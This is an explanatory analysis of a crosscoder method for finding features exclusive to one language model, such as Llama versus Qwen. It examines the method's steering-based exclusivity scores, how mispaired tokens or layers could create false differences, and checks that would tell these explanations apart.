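The true differences between Llama and Qwen are not known, so Jiralerspong and Bricken use their stitch-based steering test to score how exclusive a feature is. Each model answers three open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me something", at steering strengths from 0 to 10. Claude rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The researchers checked 25 of the ratings by hand.

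DFC-exclusive features received a score of 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's most one-sided features. All the steered features that the paper highlights also received a 5.

The stitch does not use the crosscoder's dictionary, but it is probably not independent of how the activations were paired. The researchers trained it on "a separate dataset of paired activations" and describe no second way of making pairs, so it presumably relies on the same token rule and the same layers. New pairs made the same way would not correct a systematic error in the token rule or the choice of layers. The score also rises when a stitch misses a real counterpart, as Chen and colleagues' stitch did for Greek.

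A random sample of features with perfect scores suggests that this happens often. Llama's include hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's include leap years, marriage customs and Django, a tool for building websites. Both models very likely have a direction for winter weather. Jiralerspong and Bricken also scored features from the shared partition, and the fraction of those that fail to transfer would roughly estimate how often the stitch is at fault.

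The formula itself may add to the problem. As printed, it translates a feature as

$$d_{\text{target}}=W d_{\text{source}}+b$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the stitch's matrix and constant. A feature's decoder vector is a direction, so the constant should drop out, as it does in Chen and colleagues' transfer of steering vectors. If the code follows the formula, every translated feature carries the same extra push. In three of the five published examples, Qwen drifts into repetitive sentences about "the user", although the original Llama features concern floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. A common constant could cause this, but so could a tendency in Qwen to break down in the same way under any strong steering. Steering Qwen with $b$ alone would help settle it.

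### A synthetic test with perfect pairs

The researchers could measure false positives directly only in artificial data. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, and reserved 51 for each model. To make a pair of activations, they switched on a few concepts with random strengths and added up their directions to get Model A's activation. Model B's activation used the same shared concepts at the same strengths, but a random affine transformation had changed their directions.

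On 800 million such pairs, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts placed in an exclusive partition. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm.

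The test addresses the difference in coordinates between two models, but it cannot address token or layer errors because both activations in every row come from the same draw of concepts. To include these errors, one could generate sequences and delay some concepts by one token in Model B, or leave out some shared concepts as if Model B had not yet computed them. The number of shared concepts that then appeared as exclusive would measure the effect of the errors. The existing result still helps interpret the real comparisons because it shows that a DFC can produce false differences even when all activations are correctly paired.

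### How a wrong pair can pass for a difference

The second comparison lends itself to an example. One of the GPT-OSS-exclusive features responds to text about drug synthesis, and the researchers see no clear reason for it to be exclusive. Suppose that both models form this concept 47 per cent of the way through their layers. It would then be present after layer 12 of GPT-OSS but not until after layer 17 of the DeepSeek model:

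| | GPT-OSS, after layer 12 | DeepSeek, after layer 16 | DeepSeek, after layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the concept | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With layers 12 and 16, the best fit is a feature that writes only to GPT-OSS, and the DFC has a partition for such features. The exclusivity score would not catch the mistake, because a stitch trained on the same two layers would have no examples of the concept on the DeepSeek side. The transfer would probably fail, and the feature would score 5. Real concepts build up over several layers, so the effect would be less clear-cut.

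Token errors would instead produce pairs of features with much the same description, one in each exclusive partition. Suppose both models have a concept at the same word, but the token pairs are off by one. One row then has the concept only in Model A, and a neighbouring row has it only in Model B. If a shared feature has equally long decoder vectors for the two models, its best strength is 0.5 in each row, which leaves a total squared error of 1. Two exclusive features reduce the error to 0.

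Jiralerspong and Bricken found that Llama and Qwen both have features classed as exclusive for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Most of these topics recur in the second comparison. The researchers list these features as potential alignment failures, meaning that the method may have failed to match them across the models. They also speculate that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms, since both respond to such prompts with similar refusals.

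Mismatched layers, or a DFC that fills its reserved places with shared concepts, seem more likely than token errors to be the main cause. If one occurrence in a hundred were wrongly paired, a shared feature would still describe the other 99 with half as many active features as separate features would need. Token errors would split a concept only if they were concentrated on it, which is plausible for emoji or long numbers but not for violence.

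These checks would help to distinguish the explanations:

1. Measure how strongly twin features correlate over the same text, then shift one model's tokens by one or two places. If the correlation rises after the shift, the token pairing is wrong. If it is already high without a shift, the DFC has split a shared concept.
2. Retrain the DFC with layers 17, 18 and 19 of the DeepSeek model. A feature that stops being exclusive at one of them was probably a layer error.
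3. Test the feature only at words that both tokenizers keep whole, which removes the problem of incompletely assembled words.
4. Train a DFC on two copies of the same model, first with correct pairs and then with pairs shifted by one token or one layer. Every exclusive feature is false here, so the two runs give the error rate with and without bad pairing.
5. Look for the concept in the second model without a stitch, by training a probe on its activations at several layers.

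The fourth check is probably the best place to start, because the right answer is known in advance.

### A screening tool, by its authors' account

Jiralerspong and Bricken do not claim that most of their exclusive features are real differences. They recommend the method as a first screening step, to be followed by steering and other tests. The numbers support that caution:

| | Llama | Qwen | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
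|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive features with a usable description | 4,133 | 5,129 | 5,455 | 5,376 |
| Flagged as worth examining | 351 | 251 | 276 | 185 |
| Highlighted after steering | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The last row counts only the clearest examples, not every feature that might pass. The researchers caution that a CCP feature exclusive to Qwen does not imply that Llama lacks information about the CCP, only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction. Even the absence of a counterpart is inferred through the stitch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the study's method among those that can produce false exclusive features, and recommends treating exclusive features as hypotheses.

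Later work has reused the DFC, but on easier pairs. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. Amplifying one exclusive feature raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points, while a standard crosscoder needed 33 features for a gain of 70 points. The exclusive features did not capture the whole difference between the models. Penalising them moved some of the information about tools into the shared features, so an auditor who reads only the exclusive ones could miss part of what changed.

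*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also compares base models with narrow fine-tunes and assumes matched pairs. In both studies, the two models have the same tokenizer, depth and width, so neither study tests the pairing rules. Anthropic had not yet applied the method to frontier models when it described the work in March 2026.
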